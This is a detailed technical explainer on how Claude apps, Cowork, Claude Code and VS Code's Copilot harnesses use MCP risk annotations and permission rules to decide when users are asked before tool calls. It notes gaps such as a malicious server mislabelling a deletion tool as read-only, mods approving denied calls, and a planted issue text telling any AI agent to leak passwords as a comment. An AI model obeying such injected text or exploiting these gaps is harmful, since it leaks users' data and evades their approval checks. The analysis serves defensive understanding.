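A company can restrict what its members choose. Owners on Team and Enterprise plans set an organisation-wide policy for each tool. Enterprise plans add *custom roles*, sets of permissions that administrators assign to groups of staff. Anthropic's *Manage custom roles on Enterprise plans* gives the order in which the layers combine:

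1. Each role gives the tool a level: "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked".
2. If a member has several roles, Claude takes the most permissive of their levels.
3. Claude compares that result with the organisation's policy and takes the stricter of the two. This is the member's ceiling.
4. The member picks a personal setting, "Always allow", "Ask" or "Never", within that ceiling.

The ceiling is either the organisation's policy or the most permissive setting among the member's roles, whichever is stricter. Suppose someone has a contractor role that blocks `delete_project` and an engineering role that sets it to "Always allow", while the organisation's policy is "Needs approval". The two roles together yield "Always allow", and the policy lowers that to "Needs approval". This person can delete projects after confirming each call, even though the contractor role was meant to prevent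 it. To block the tool for them, an administrator has to block it in both roles or in the organisation's policy.

When an administrator sets a tool to "Always allow", members can choose the same setting for themselves. Claude stops asking members who choose it, but still prompts those who leave the tool on "Ask". If the administrator sets the tool to "Needs approval" instead, members can't choose "Always allow".

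A role's default permissions depend on when an administrator created it. According to Anthropic's *Set up role-based permissions on Enterprise plans*, existing roles received "Always allow" for all connectors when the company switched the feature on, so that nobody lost access. A new role starts with "Needs approval" on every connector. That setting applies to all of a connector's tools, including those that only read data, so Claude asks before using `search_issues` however its author has labelled it. An administrator can avoid this by setting permissions for each tool individually. In Anthropic's example, a role lets members search the issue tracker Jira with approval and blocks every other Jira tool. If a member asks Claude to create a ticket, Claude replies that it has no tool for that.

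An unexpected prompt is easy to misdiagnose. Role limits apply only to members whose account type is "Custom", so an owner who tests a connector may see fewer prompts than staff do. Members see the same message for a blocked tool whichever layer blocked it. Administrators can view a member's combined roles, but they must still compare them with the organisation's policy.

Anthropic enforces these limits on its own servers, so they apply in the web, desktop and mobile apps and in Cowork. A blocked tool may still look active in the phone app's settings, but calls to it fail. If the permissions temporarily fail to load, Claude denies access until they do. The limits don't cover a connector that a member runs locally, because its traffic doesn't pass through Anthropic's connector service.

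### When "Always allow" still produces a prompt

Suppose a company on the Enterprise plan has added the sample tracker as a connector. The organisation's policy and every role's grant for `add_comment` are "Always allow", and a member has chosen the same setting. In an ordinary chat, Claude posts comments without asking the member. If the member gives Claude the same job in Cowork with the mode set to "Manually approve", a prompt appears.

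The cause is a separate organisation setting, *Allow "Always allow" for connector tools*, which controls only write-capable tools in Cowork and is off by default. While it is off, Claude ignores members' saved approvals for these tools, and the "Allow for all tasks" button in the approval dialog is greyed out. No role grant can override this, so an owner has to turn the setting on.

Until then, the member has to approve the tool again in each new task, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans*. The company's training course instead describes members confirming "each write". If one approval lasts for a whole task, a member who agrees to the first `delete_project` call may also have agreed to the next.

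This gate doesn't apply to tools that the connector annotates as read-only. Anthropic says most custom connectors don't annotate their tools, so the gate covers every tool on them. This is the company's most definite published rule on how its apps treat a missing hint. In Cowork, `search_issues` keeps its saved approval, while `export_report`, which also only reads but isn't annotated, loses it. The member can't fix this, and an administrator can't without also removing the gate for real writes. The server's author can fix it by adding `readOnlyHint: true` to the tool.

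Anthropic also limits standing approvals in its browser extension. According to the *Claude for Chrome permissions guide*, a user who has chosen to always allow actions on a website still gets a prompt before Claude downloads a file, enters potentially sensitive information or grants an authorisation. The kind of action triggers these prompts, so the user doesn't depend on a label from an outside developer.

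### Directory rules that make hints more dependable

Anthropic decides which servers appear in its Connectors Directory, so it can improve the hints before Claude reads them. The directory's policy requires servers to provide all applicable annotations, "in particular readOnlyHint, destructiveHint, and title". Under the review criteria, each tool needs a title and the hint that fits: `readOnlyHint: true` if it only reads data, or `destructiveHint: true` if it modifies or deletes data. The submission portal flags any tool that lacks them. OpenAI has a comparable review, and Nuri (2025), in a post updated in October 2026, counts the two companies' requirements among the main changes to annotations since the hints appeared.

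OpenAI reserves `destructiveHint` for tools whose outcomes are difficult or impossible to reverse, while Anthropic asks for it on any tool that modifies data. A tool that changes an issue's title, which anyone can change back, should arguably be marked false for OpenAI and true for Anthropic. `add_comment` is a borderline case for Anthropic. MCP's definition supports its present value of false because it adds to an issue without altering existing content, but a reviewer might count a new comment as a modification. OpenAI also requires `openWorldHint`, which Anthropic's criteria don't single out.

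Under a second rule, Anthropic rejects any tool that can make both safe and unsafe web requests. No single hint could describe such a tool. Each web request has a *method*, such as GET to fetch something or DELETE to remove it. The rule counts GET, HEAD and OPTIONS as safe, and POST, PUT, PATCH and DELETE as unsafe. The typical example is a catch-all tool, called something like `api_request`, that takes the method as an input. Its author must split it into a read-only tool and at least one write tool, preferably with separate tools for creating, updating and deleting. Explaining in the description which operations are safe doesn't satisfy the rule.

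For many listed servers, the split solves the problem of fixed hints, which the protocol's discussion group has not yet resolved. It works less clearly for databases, because a tool that sends every query by POST uses the same method whatever the query does.

In a version of its directory FAQ online in April 2026, Anthropic said missing annotations were the top reason for delay or rejection. It said they accounted for 30% of rejections and warned that leaving them out led to "immediate rejection". It didn't say how many submissions it had counted or over what period. By May, Anthropic had published a much shorter FAQ without the figure. Developers applied through a form in April but now use a portal that points out missing hints before they submit, so the share could well be lower today.

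The April FAQ may even have caused some mistakes. Its sample code placed `readOnlyHint` next to the name in the tool's definition, but MCP requires the hint inside the `annotations` object. The sample was perhaps meant as shorthand, but an author who copied it exactly would have sent Claude an unannotated tool.

These rules are better at ensuring that tools have hints than at ensuring that the hints are accurate. Anthropic scans each new submission automatically and by default lists it as a *Community* connector, which nobody has reviewed in depth. Some connectors later become *Verified*, after reviewers have run a functional test of each tool. Anthropic cautions that verification is neither a security audit nor a guarantee, and that a connector's developer can change its tools afterwards. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, the developer only has to update the server, without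 resubmitting the connector, and Claude picks up the new tools the next time it connects. No re-review is scheduled. The directory policy mentions "ongoing reviews", so Anthropic may still catch a bad change, but not necessarily before the user's next call.

The labels also have no documented effect on the approval gate. A listed connector's tools run the same way whether it is Verified or Community. The labels are informational. For example, before connecting a Community connector, the user sees a reminder that Anthropic hasn't reviewed it in depth.

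### Connectors that nobody has reviewed

Users can bypass the directory and add a *custom connector* by entering a server's address. Anthropic has not reviewed such a server. Its developer doesn't have to supply hints or put reading and writing in separate tools, so a catch-all tool that the directory would reject still works in a custom connector.

Anthropic's *Directory vs custom* explains that listed and custom connectors run on the same infrastructure but differ in review, discovery and some features. For instance, Claude never suggests a custom connector in a chat. Anthropic's comparison of the two also shows a difference in the prompts for opening links, which are separate from any prompts for tool calls. The developer of a listed connector can declare web addresses that open without a prompt, whereas a custom connector always triggers one.

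Anthropic publishes no rule that Claude must treat a custom connector's `readOnlyHint` as untrusted. Cowork's exemption for read-only tools depends on the connector's own annotations, even for unreviewed servers. If a malicious author marked `delete_project` as read-only and the member had saved an approval for it, the tool could presumably get past the Cowork gate. The false label should also put the tool in the read-only group, so it would remain available if an administrator had blocked only the write/delete group. Under MCP's trust rule, this design is sound only if adding a connector counts as trusting its author. That reading is consistent with Anthropic's advice to connect only to servers from trusted organisations.

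Administrators can set an individual tool to "Needs approval" or "Blocked" after reading its name and description, and Claude will apply that level regardless of the tool's annotations.

Claude Science, another Anthropic product, is more cautious. According to Anthropic's documentation, every tool from a custom connector starts at "Ask each time", and the user can then relax individual tools or skip approvals for the whole connector. A false `readOnlyHint` therefore doesn't let a tool skip approval at first, but neither does a true one, so the user has to approve harmless searches until they change the setting.

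### The four sample tools in Claude

The table assumes that a company on an Enterprise plan has added the tracker as a custom connector with its original hints, and that Cowork is in "Manually approve" mode. The results can differ in "Automatically approve" mode, and Hartherz warns that "Needs approval" amounts to permission in that mode.

| Setting | `search_issues` | `add_comment` | `delete_project` | `export_report` |
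|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat, permissive policy and roles, member has changed nothing | May run | Probably asks | Probably asks | Probably asks |
| Chat, "Always allow" at every layer | Runs | Runs | Runs | Runs |
| Cowork, same settings, extra write gate at its default | Runs | Asks | Asks | Asks |
| Chat, member's only role left at "Needs approval" | Asks | Asks | Asks | Asks |
| Chat, reads on "Always allow", write/delete group blocked | Runs | Unavailable | Unavailable | Probably unavailable |

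The first row is the least certain because it depends on the word "can" and on the connector makers' conflicting accounts. In the second and fourth rows, the hints have no effect because a person has already chosen the same level for all four tools.

Hints make a documented difference in the Cowork row, where Claude runs the annotated search without asking but stops for approval before running the unannotated `export_report`. They probably make a larger difference in the last row, where Claude can't see `export_report` and so can't ask to use it. The member may never learn that the company's tracker can produce reports.

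## Claude Code and its permission rules

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, runs in terminals, code editors and the Claude desktop app. Risk hints matter less in Claude Code than in Cowork, where a read-only label lets a saved approval remain in effect. The outcome of an MCP call depends mainly on the tool's name and the rules that the user, a colleague or an administrator has written for that name. `readOnlyHint` mostly affects how calls run. Leaving aside auto mode, in which a second model reviews calls for the user, Anthropic documents only one mode where the hint can prevent a permission prompt.

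### Rules that name a server and a tool

Claude Code gives each MCP tool a name in the form `mcp__server__tool`. If a user has added the sample tracker under the name `tracker`, its search tool becomes `mcp__tracker__search_issues`. A permission rule puts one of these names, or a pattern that matches several, on one of three lists. An allow rule lets the tool run without approval, an ask rule forces a prompt, and a deny rule blocks it.

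Claude Code checks the deny list first, then ask, then allow, and applies the first rule that matches. Anthropic explains that a more specific rule gets no priority. A user who denies `mcp__tracker__*`, which matches all four sample tools, therefore can't permit the search tool with a separate allow rule. Because ask rules come before allow rules, a user can allow everything on the tracker and put `delete_project` on the ask list.

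Claude Code limits wildcards more in allow rules than in deny rules. The deny rule `mcp__*` hides every MCP tool from Claude, but Claude Code skips the same pattern in an allow rule, which has to name the server. Claude Code accepts `mcp__github__get_*`, but allowing that pattern means trusting the server's author to reserve `get_` for read-only tools, which takes about as much trust as believing the author's `readOnlyHint`. An allow pattern can also match tools that don't exist yet, so a new tool may already have permission to run when it is added. According to Anthropic, a server can announce changes to its tools during a session, and Claude Code then fetches the new list.

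A user can block a particular input value for an MCP tool with a deny rule on the command line, but allow rules can't restrict the tool's inputs. An allow rule for `delete_project` therefore covers every project in the tracker.

### The order of checks

Anthropic gives the full order in its guide to the Agent SDK, a kit for building applications on top of Claude Code:

1. **Hooks.** These are the user's own scripts, which run before the call. A hook can block the call, but its approval doesn't override the deny and ask rules.
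2. **Deny rules.** A match refuses the call in every permission mode.
3. **Ask rules.** A match leads to a prompt, even in the mode that otherwise skips prompts.
4. **Permission mode.** Depending on the mode, Claude Code may approve the call here or pass it on.
5. **Allow rules.** A match runs the call.
6. **The prompt.** The user decides. An application built with the SDK receives the question through a function called `canUseTool` and can put it to its own user.

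Unlike the generic gate, Claude Code has no separate step for reading the hint. It also checks ask rules before the permission mode, so an ask rule for one tool still applies when the user has chosen a more permissive mode for the whole session.

Hooks can make distinctions that rules can't, because a hook runs a script that can examine a call's inputs. A company could write a hook that approves `delete_project` for a test project and blocks it for any other.

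The six steps are a reliable guide only to sessions without *mods*, which are extensions whose code Claude Code runs. If a computer has no centrally managed settings and the user isn't signed in through a Team or Enterprise plan, a mod can approve a call that a deny rule refuses. Mods can also call MCP tools themselves. According to Anthropic's changelog, these calls raise no permission prompt, even when one of the user's own ask rules applies.

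### What each permission mode does with an MCP tool

Interactive sessions in the terminal and in Visual Studio Code now start in auto mode by default. The user has to choose one of five other modes to get fixed rules. The table assumes that no hook, deny rule or ask rule has settled the call, and that the tool doesn't require a prompt of its own.

| Mode | MCP tool with no allow rule | MCP tool with an allow rule |
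|---|---|---|
| Manual | Asks | Runs |
| Accept edits | Asks | Runs |
| Plan | If marked read-only, a model reviews the call, or the user does when that review is off; otherwise probably asks | Runs if marked read-only; otherwise unclear |
| Don't ask | Refuses | Runs |
| Bypass permissions | Runs | Runs |

Accept-edits mode approves changes that Claude makes with Claude Code's own file tools and a few shell commands, such as `mkdir` and `mv`, inside the working directory. It does not approve edits made through an MCP server, even when the files are on the same computer.

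Plan mode is for exploring a codebase and proposing changes before making them. Claude's own file edits need approval in this mode even when an allow rule matches. Anthropic doesn't say whether the same applies to an MCP tool that writes, such as `add_comment`.

Don't-ask mode is for automated jobs where nobody can answer a prompt. In this mode, Claude Code refuses every call that would otherwise prompt the user, including calls that match an ask rule. Bypass mode instead allows most of these calls without a prompt, and Anthropic recommends it only in isolated environments such as containers. In bypass mode, deny rules still block calls and ask rules still prompt the user, but allow rules have no effect.

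Runs started with `claude -p`, the command for scripts, begin in Manual mode unless the user chooses another. In these runs, Claude Code refuses calls that need approval unless a rule, hook or callback approves them. A script whose author expects `readOnlyHint` to let its MCP searches run without approval could therefore fail without showing a prompt.

### How Claude Code saves an approval

A typical prompt lets the user approve the call once, approve it and not be asked again, or decline. When Claude Code saves an approval permanently, it writes an allow rule to `.claude/settings.local.json` at the root of the git repository. The rule then applies to later sessions anywhere in that repository, including its additional working copies, but not to the user's other projects. Outside a repository, and on Windows, Claude Code chooses the file's location differently.

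Anthropic doesn't specify how long approvals last for MCP tools. The May 2026 edition of its *Configure permissions* has a table saying that approvals for shell commands last permanently within a project and approvals for file edits last until the session ends, but the table has no row for MCP. Anthropic says that prompts for certain specially marked MCP tools lack the "don't ask again" option, which implies that prompts for ordinary ones have it. Choosing that option for `add_comment` probably creates a permanent rule for `mcp__tracker__add_comment` in that project. The user can check with `/permissions`, which lists every rule and its source file, and can remove the rule there.

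Colleagues can share rules through a file in the repository. Claude Code applies shared allow rules only after the user confirms in a dialog that they trust the folder, but it applies shared deny and ask rules immediately because they can only restrict what Claude does. A repository can also list MCP servers to connect to. In an interactive session, Claude Code asks the user to approve those servers first, and a freshly cloned repository can't approve its own servers. A `claude -p` run can't show that question and loads the servers without asking.

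Administrators can overrule saved approvals. They can make Claude Code ignore permission rules in all settings files except centrally managed ones. They can also require approval for a tool on a claude.ai connector. Claude Code then asks on every call, even in bypass mode or when an allow rule covers the tool, and doesn't offer to remember the answer.

An administrator's approval requirement doesn't reach Claude Code when it runs in the desktop app, either on the user's own machine or over a remote SSH connection. The session's ordinary rules apply instead, so if a developer has an allow rule for the connector's `delete_project` tool, Claude Code could delete a project without asking. The administrator can prevent this by blocking the tool, because the desktop app removes blocked tools before it passes the connector to Claude Code.

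### What `readOnlyHint` changes

The main documented purpose of `readOnlyHint` is to let Claude call read-only tools in parallel. The September 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Give Claude custom tools*, a guide for developers who build tools into their own applications, says that the hint controls whether Claude can do this and describes the other three hints as "informational only". Anthropic's November guide confirms the parallel calls for MCP servers generally. For example, Claude could run several `search_issues` queries at once, which saves time and is safe because none of them changes anything.

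By November, Claude Code also used the hint to decide whether to repeat a call. If the connection to a remote server closes while a call is waiting for an answer, Claude Code can't tell whether the server carried the call out. It can repeat the call once if the tool has `readOnlyHint` or `idempotentHint` set to true, so the description of `idempotentHint` as merely informational is out of date. Neither hint is true for `add_comment`, so a dropped connection may produce an error, but Claude Code won't repeat the call and risk posting the comment twice.

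Anthropic doesn't say outright that Manual mode ignores `readOnlyHint` when deciding whether to ask, but its documentation gives strong evidence that it does. *Choose a permission mode* summarises what runs without asking in that mode as "reads only", but Anthropic's examples of such reads are Claude Code's own operations, such as opening a file or searching its text, rather than calls to MCP tools such as `search_issues`. In plan mode, Claude Code still asks about MCP tools marked read-only if the model's review is off, and it would be strange for Manual mode, which Anthropic recommends for reviewing every action yourself, to be more lenient. Anthropic also tells developers to put a tool on the allow list if they want it to run without a prompt, and doesn't offer the hint as an alternative.

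In plan mode, when a tool is marked read-only, Claude Code can send the call to the model that reviews actions in auto mode instead of asking the user. It does this if auto mode is available and no allow rule already approves the call. If the model approves, the call runs without a prompt. This review is on by default, and setting `useAutoModeDuringPlan` to false turns it off.

The hint may also affect hooks in plan mode, where a hook's approval has no effect on a call that isn't read-only. If Claude Code uses the hint to decide which MCP calls are read-only here, a hook could approve `search_issues` but not `export_report`, which has no hints. Anthropic doesn't say how Claude Code decides this.

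A false hint does limited damage because the hint has so little effect on permissions. If a malicious author marked `delete_project` as read-only, Claude Code would still ask the user before running it in Manual mode. It might run two deletions in parallel, or repeat one after a dropped connection, but only after the first call had passed the permission check. In plan mode, the label would let a model decide instead of the user, and the model might be fooled. Anthropic advises clients in its SDK reference not to rely on the hints for security decisions, and Claude Code mostly follows that advice.

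### A flag that always brings up a prompt

A server's author can't use a hint to skip Claude Code's prompt in Manual mode, but can require one. An MCP tool's definition can include an object called `_meta`, which holds extra data and is separate from the annotations. If the author sets the field `anthropic/requiresUserInteraction` to true there, Claude Code asks the user before every call, even in accept-edits, auto and bypass modes. The prompt has no "don't ask again" option, and neither an allow rule nor approval from a hook or a mod skips it. In don't-ask mode, Claude Code refuses the call instead.

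Claude Code also tries to make sure that a person answers the permission question for a flagged tool. Some users of `claude -p` connect a program that answers permission questions automatically, but Claude Code refuses a call to a flagged tool even if that program approves it. Where users can normally approve calls with one tap, as in the Remote Control feature, Claude Code requires the full prompt for these tools. An application built with the Agent SDK can approve the call through its callback, because Anthropic expects the application to show the request to its user, but Claude Code relies on the developer to have built the application that way.

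Anthropic intends the flag for tools whose prompt exists to get a person's agreement, such as when someone consents to something or grants access. If Claude Code approved the prompt automatically, no human would have agreed.

Claude Code can safely obey this flag even from an untrusted server because setting it wrongly can only add prompts, unlike a `readOnlyHint` that skips them. The flag doesn't protect against malicious authors, who would leave it out, but it lets honest authors mark the few operations that need a person. If an overcautious author set it on `search_issues`, the tool would be tedious in an interactive session and unusable in don't-ask mode, and the user couldn't fix either problem with a permission rule.

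`destructiveHint` can also make Claude Code stricter in a narrower case. Developers who use the TypeScript version of the Agent SDK can give their own tools an `always_ask` policy, which stops allow rules from approving calls to them. In auto and plan modes, the reviewing model may still approve some of these calls before the developer's callback runs, unless the tool sets `destructiveHint: true`. The developer has to set the hint explicitly because Anthropic warns that a missing hint counts as false here. MCP's default is true, so a developer who relied on that default for a destructive tool would lose the extra check.

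### What the developers of XcodeBuildMCP expected

Some server authors expect the hints to do more. XcodeBuildMCP is a server that lets agents build and test apps for Apple devices. The contributor bryankthompson (2025), in *feat*, added annotations to all its tools so that clients like Claude Code could "auto-approve read-only tools" and ask before destructive ones. The project merged the change on 24 December. It marks 16 tools as read-only, such as those that list devices or take a screenshot, and 48 as destructive, including the ones that tap the screen or run tests. (The description gives a total of 66 tools, but its own breakdown adds up to 64.)

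The expectation was reasonable, given how clients most often use the hints, but the change is weak evidence about Claude Code. A note in the description says that Claude Code generated it, so the claim may have started as a model's assumption about its own host. CodeRabbit, an AI code review tool, then repeated the claim when it commented that a testing tool marked destructive would need manual approval. The contributor's test plan includes checking that "compatible clients" approve the read-only tools automatically, but doesn't name a client or version.

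Anthropic's 2026 documentation describes no such automatic approval in Manual mode, but Claude Code may have behaved differently in December 2025. Under the current rules, the annotations let the 16 tools run in parallel and, in plan mode, may send their calls to a model. A user who wants the tools to run without a prompt in Manual mode has to write allow rules. If the server is named `xcode` in Claude Code, the patterns `mcp__xcode__get_*` and `mcp__xcode__list_*` cover eight of the tools, and the other eight need their own rules. The project's developers can't grant these permissions through the server, but a team that uses it can put the rules in its repository's shared settings.

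### The four sample tools in Manual mode

The table applies when the user has added the tracker directly to Claude Code under the name `tracker`, with its original hints and no hooks or mods.

| Rules in force | `search_issues` | `add_comment` | `delete_project` | `export_report` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Asks | Asks | Asks | Asks |
| Allow `mcp__tracker__search_issues` | Runs | Asks | Asks | Asks |
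| Allow `mcp__tracker__*` | Runs | Runs | Runs | Runs |
| Allow `mcp__tracker__*`, ask for `mcp__tracker__delete_project` | Runs | Runs | Asks | Runs |

The `search_issues` entry in the first row depends on the inference that Manual mode ignores `readOnlyHint`. If that inference is right, Claude Code isn't over-prompting when it asks before the search, because Anthropic's rule doesn't guarantee that an MCP search will run without a prompt.

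In Manual mode, the user can allow `export_report`, which is missing a hint, by name as easily as the annotated search tool. But accurate hints don't save the user any work. Someone who connects a server with 50 correctly annotated tools still has to decide which ones to allow, or answer the prompts as they come.

The last row comes closest to the policy that MCP's hints suggest, because the user sees a prompt only before the deletion. However, the user has to know which tool is dangerous and write the ask rule for it. The tracker's author could get the same result by setting the interaction flag on `delete_project`. Users who had allowed the whole server would then see a prompt before each deletion without changing their rules.

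## Visual Studio Code before and after its change of agent runtime

Visual Studio Code (VS Code), Microsoft's code editor, currently has two runtimes for its Copilot agent, and Microsoft describes the role of risk hints differently for each. In the older runtime, `readOnlyHint` affects whether the editor asks the user before a call, and `openWorldHint` affects whether it asks again before the model reads the result. For the newer one, Microsoft tells server authors not to assume that marking a tool as read-only will prevent a prompt. Microsoft will remove the older runtime by February 2027, so the same server may trigger different prompts after the change.

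### The Local and Copilot harnesses

Microsoft calls this kind of runtime a *harness*. According to VS Code's *Understand agent harnesses*, the harness gives the model its instructions and a list of tools. When the model requests a tool, the harness applies the approval rules, sends the call to wherever the tool runs, and returns the result to the model. The approval gate is therefore part of the harness, so changing the harness also changes the gate.

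The *Local harness* is VS Code's own, and its agent stops when the user closes the editor window. The *Copilot harness* uses the Copilot SDK, a runtime that VS Code shares with the GitHub Copilot app and Copilot CLI, GitHub's command-line agent. It runs inside a program called the Agent Host, which keeps sessions going after the window closes. The VS Code team made the change partly to support long-running sessions and to let users move a session between different parts of the editor (*Introducing the Agent Host for persistent, portable agent sessions*, 2026).

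The names are easy to misread because both harnesses can run on the user's own machine and neither name refers to the language model. In an example from VS Code's *Choose an agent harness*, someone selects a Claude model in a Copilot session. The session still uses the Copilot harness, so Claude Code's permission rules don't apply. VS Code has a separate harness for Codex and another for Claude, which uses Anthropic's Agent SDK and has its own permission modes.

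In the editor window, the chat title starts with the name of the harness. A conversation can change harness partway through, so an unexpected prompt may be due to the harness rather than the server. A user can hand a Local session over to Copilot, and Microsoft warns that the available tools and permissions might change. If company policy requires the Copilot harness, opening an old Local conversation can also move it there. However, according to VS Code's *Agent Host architecture*, certain sessions from before the change continue in the extension host, the older process that also runs Local.

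### Approval before a call and approval of its result

In the Local harness, one MCP call can prompt the user twice, once before the call runs (*pre-approval*) and once before its result enters the conversation, where the model can read it (*post-approval*). Microsoft's VS Code guide for server authors, *Integrate MCP servers with Copilot*, links `readOnlyHint` to pre-approval and `openWorldHint` to post-approval.

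Microsoft says only that the hints "affect" these confirmations. The natural reading is that `readOnlyHint: true` removes the first prompt and `openWorldHint: true` adds the second, which gives four combinations for a tool with no saved approvals:

| | `openWorldHint` true | `openWorldHint` false |
|---|---|---|
| **`readOnlyHint` true** | Runs, then asks about the result | Runs, and the model reads the result |
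| **`readOnlyHint` false** | Asks before the call and again about the result | Asks before the call only |

The second prompt dates from 12 November 2025. Microsoft's release notes for VS Code, *October 2025 (version 1.106)* (2025), present it as protection against prompt injection. The prompt applied to `#fetch`, the editor's tool for reading web pages, and to MCP tools that declare `openWorldHint`.

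A read-only tool can need this protection even when its label is accurate. Suppose the sample tracker were open to the public, and a stranger filed an issue whose text told any AI agent to look for passwords in the user's project and post them as a comment. Finding that issue with `search_issues` would change nothing, but it would put the stranger's text in the conversation alongside the user's instructions. The model might then obey that text and do the damage with its next call. According to the March post on the Model Context Protocol blog, the other three hints mostly help a client decide whether to ask the user before a call, while `openWorldHint` also concerns what the output might bring into the conversation.

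Post-approval lets the user read the search result before it enters the conversation, and keep it out. This only works if the user reads the result, and an attacker can hide a sentence in a long one. Post-approval also can't undo the call, so if the model put something private in its query, the tracker has already received it.

The Local harness makes the same distinction for web pages. Approving a request lets the agent contact a site, which could leak data to it, and approving the response lets the site's text into the chat. If a site is on the user's list of trusted domains, VS Code skips the request approval but still asks the user to approve the response, unless the user has separately approved responses from that domain. Checking the response makes sense when a site has a reputable owner but publishes text from strangers. The same applies to MCP servers. VS Code's security guidance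 cautions that trusting a publisher or connecting a server doesn't establish that every result is safe.

Post-approval has a gap for unannotated tools. MCP's default for a missing `openWorldHint` is true, so a host that followed the protocol would ask the user to review what `export_report` returns. Microsoft's release notes limit the review to tools that *declare* the hint. Taken literally, that means the Local harness passes the result of `export_report` straight to the model. This would fit Microsoft's rule but be under-prompting by the protocol's cautious default.

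This also gives server authors a reason to add `readOnlyHint`, because their users get an extra prompt without it. But it may discourage them from adding `openWorldHint`, because leaving it out probably means one fewer prompt.

Even a careful author may find `openWorldHint` hard to set. The Model Context Protocol post points out that "external" could mean outside a company's network or just outside the user's machine, depending on where the server runs. If the company behind the sample tracker started letting customers file issues, the tools' closed-world labels would become wrong with no change to the server's code, and the Local harness would keep skipping the review.

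The two prompts protect less against a malicious server than against hostile text that arrives through a legitimate one. A malicious author can mark a tool as both read-only and closed-world, and under Microsoft's rule the Local harness would then show neither prompt. Microsoft's guide has no separate rule for hints from untrusted servers.

`destructiveHint` has no documented effect in either harness. Microsoft's guide for server authors doesn't mention it, so `add_comment` and `delete_project` presumably get the same confirmation dialog, and the user has to tell them apart by their names and inputs.

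### Why older accounts of read-only tools are incomplete

In April 2025, shortly after MCP gained its hints, Wullems wrote in *GitHub Copilot Agent Tool calling* that VS Code's agent asked permission by default before running an MCP tool. GitHub's *Safeguarding VS Code against prompt injections*, written when the editor's agent mode was new, likewise states that VS Code always asks before an MCP tool runs. Neither of these early descriptions mentions an exception for read-only tools, though Microsoft's current guide implies one for the Local harness.

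Since November 2025, VS Code's review of results can interrupt the user even when a tool only reads, and some settings force a prompt whatever the tool's label. So the opposite summary, that VS Code never asks about read-only tools, is also inaccurate, and it describes only one of the two harnesses.

Microsoft's guide tells server authors that approval in the Copilot harness depends on the session's permissions, the organisation's policy and any existing approvals. It advises them not to assume that every call prompts the user or that `readOnlyHint` bypasses approval, because annotations "describe behavior, not permission grants".

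The guide does not say that the Copilot harness ignores the hint. The harness could run `search_issues` without asking in one session and ask first in another, and both would be consistent with the guide, so it is hard to show that the harness over-prompts. Anthropic's wording for the Claude apps allows similar variation.

Some evidence suggests that the newer runtime takes read-only status into account. Before it checks the user's own rules, it can approve terminal commands that only read data, and a GitHub issue about the company's coding agent describes a gate that skips the prompt only for tools explicitly marked read-only. But terminal commands aren't MCP tools, and the coding agent's rule may not apply to the editor.

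Older accounts of VS Code became incomplete gradually. In November 2025, VS Code first offered sessions with Copilot CLI, which now shares its runtime with the Copilot harness. Those sessions gained MCP support in March 2026, according to Microsoft's *GitHub Copilot Chat in VS Code*, the changelog for the editor's Copilot extension. From then on, VS Code could handle a read-only MCP tool in more than one way. In May, Vaughan (2026), in *MCP readOnlyHint in Codex CLI*, still treated "VS Code Copilot" as a single client when he listed hosts that handle annotated tools differently, and gave VS Code's confirmation dialogs as the example. Microsoft does not promise that such a summary applies to Copilot harness sessions today.

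The change may also discourage authors from labelling their tools. Vaughan describes a cycle in which server authors skip annotations because most clients ignore them, and client developers make little use of annotations because most servers lack them. An author who adds `readOnlyHint` can expect it to affect the confirmation prompt in the Local harness, but Microsoft offers no such assurance for the Copilot harness.

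It is also unclear whether the Copilot harness asks users to review MCP results (post-approval). Microsoft documents the effect of `openWorldHint` only for Local and warns authors not to assume that approvals work the same way in another harness. Its general guide to approvals describes post-approval without limiting it to Local, so Copilot may well have some form of it. When a Copilot user chooses to always allow fetching web pages from a site, the saved permission covers requests but not responses. Users who rely on reviewing MCP results in Local have reason to check that the prompt still appears in Copilot before they switch.

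### How far a saved approval reaches

When Wullems described the prompt in 2025, the user could approve a single call or allow the tool for the session, for the workspace (the project open in the editor) or always. According to VS Code's *Manage approvals and permissions*, local sessions keep their existing options, including workspace approval for tools that support it.

Microsoft describes the Copilot harness's approval scopes in detail for terminal commands, web pages and files, but not for MCP tools. "Allow Once" is the default. The user can also extend an approval to the rest of the session, or choose "Always Allow" to save it for future sessions.

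These approvals are also limited in scope. Approving the command `npm run build` doesn't approve unrelated commands, and an approval for `https://example.com` doesn't extend to its subdomains. A file approval covers one file or, when VS Code offers it, a folder, with separate approvals for reading and editing.

An MCP equivalent would let the user approve `delete_project` for a test project only. Microsoft doesn't document one and says only that the available scopes depend on the tool and the harness. The safest assumption is that an approval for an MCP tool covers any inputs the model writes.

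The Copilot harness saves an "Always" approval for only one Agent Host, and sessions on a remote machine keep their own list of approvals. A developer who chose "Always" for a command on a laptop may therefore get the prompt again when the agent works on a remote server. This isn't over-prompting, because the laptop's approval doesn't cover the server.

Since November 2025, users have been able to approve all of an MCP server's tools at once from the menu on the Allow button. This is convenient for a server whose tools only read data. For the sample tracker, it would approve `delete_project` along with `search_issues`. Microsoft mentions no exception for tools marked destructive.

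The command "Chat: Manage Tool Approval" gives finer control. It groups tools by server or extension and has separate checkboxes for running a tool without approval and for using its results without review. With the public version of the tracker, a user could let `search_issues` run without approval but still review its results. Ticking both boxes for the whole server would remove both protections, including the review of results that guards against text from strangers. Another command, "Chat: Reset Tool Confirmations", clears all saved approvals.

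### Settings and policies that keep the prompt

If a user sets a tool to `false` in `chat.tools.eligibleForAutoApproval`, VS Code ignores saved approvals for that tool and requires manual approval. The approval dialog also no longer offers to approve future calls automatically. Microsoft added the setting in its November 2025 updates and lets companies enforce it by policy.

Users can use this setting to single out destructive tools, as `destructiveHint` might have done. A user who trusts the tracker could approve the whole server and set only `delete_project` to `false`. The user should then see a prompt before each deletion but not before the server's other tools run. An ask rule in Claude Code has a similar effect. A deletion tool that the server adds later needs its own entry.

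Users can write rules for terminal commands, where `false` means that a command needs approval. In a documented exception for Copilot sessions, the newer runtime can approve a command before checking those rules if the command only reads data or runs in a sandbox with limited access to files and the network. A user who sets a read-only command such as `git status` to `false` may therefore never see a prompt for it.

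This is the clearest documented case in VS Code of a call running without a prompt despite a user's rule. Microsoft discloses the behaviour, which applies to terminal commands, so it is a design choice rather than a bug. If the runtime handled MCP calls in the same order, a server that wrongly labels a tool read-only through `readOnlyHint` could cause it to run without a prompt despite the user's `false` setting. Microsoft doesn't say whether the runtime does this. Developers have reported unnecessary prompts for their MCP tools in forum threads about ChatGPT, but there are no well-known threads like these about VS Code, so there are few developer reports to check the documentation against.

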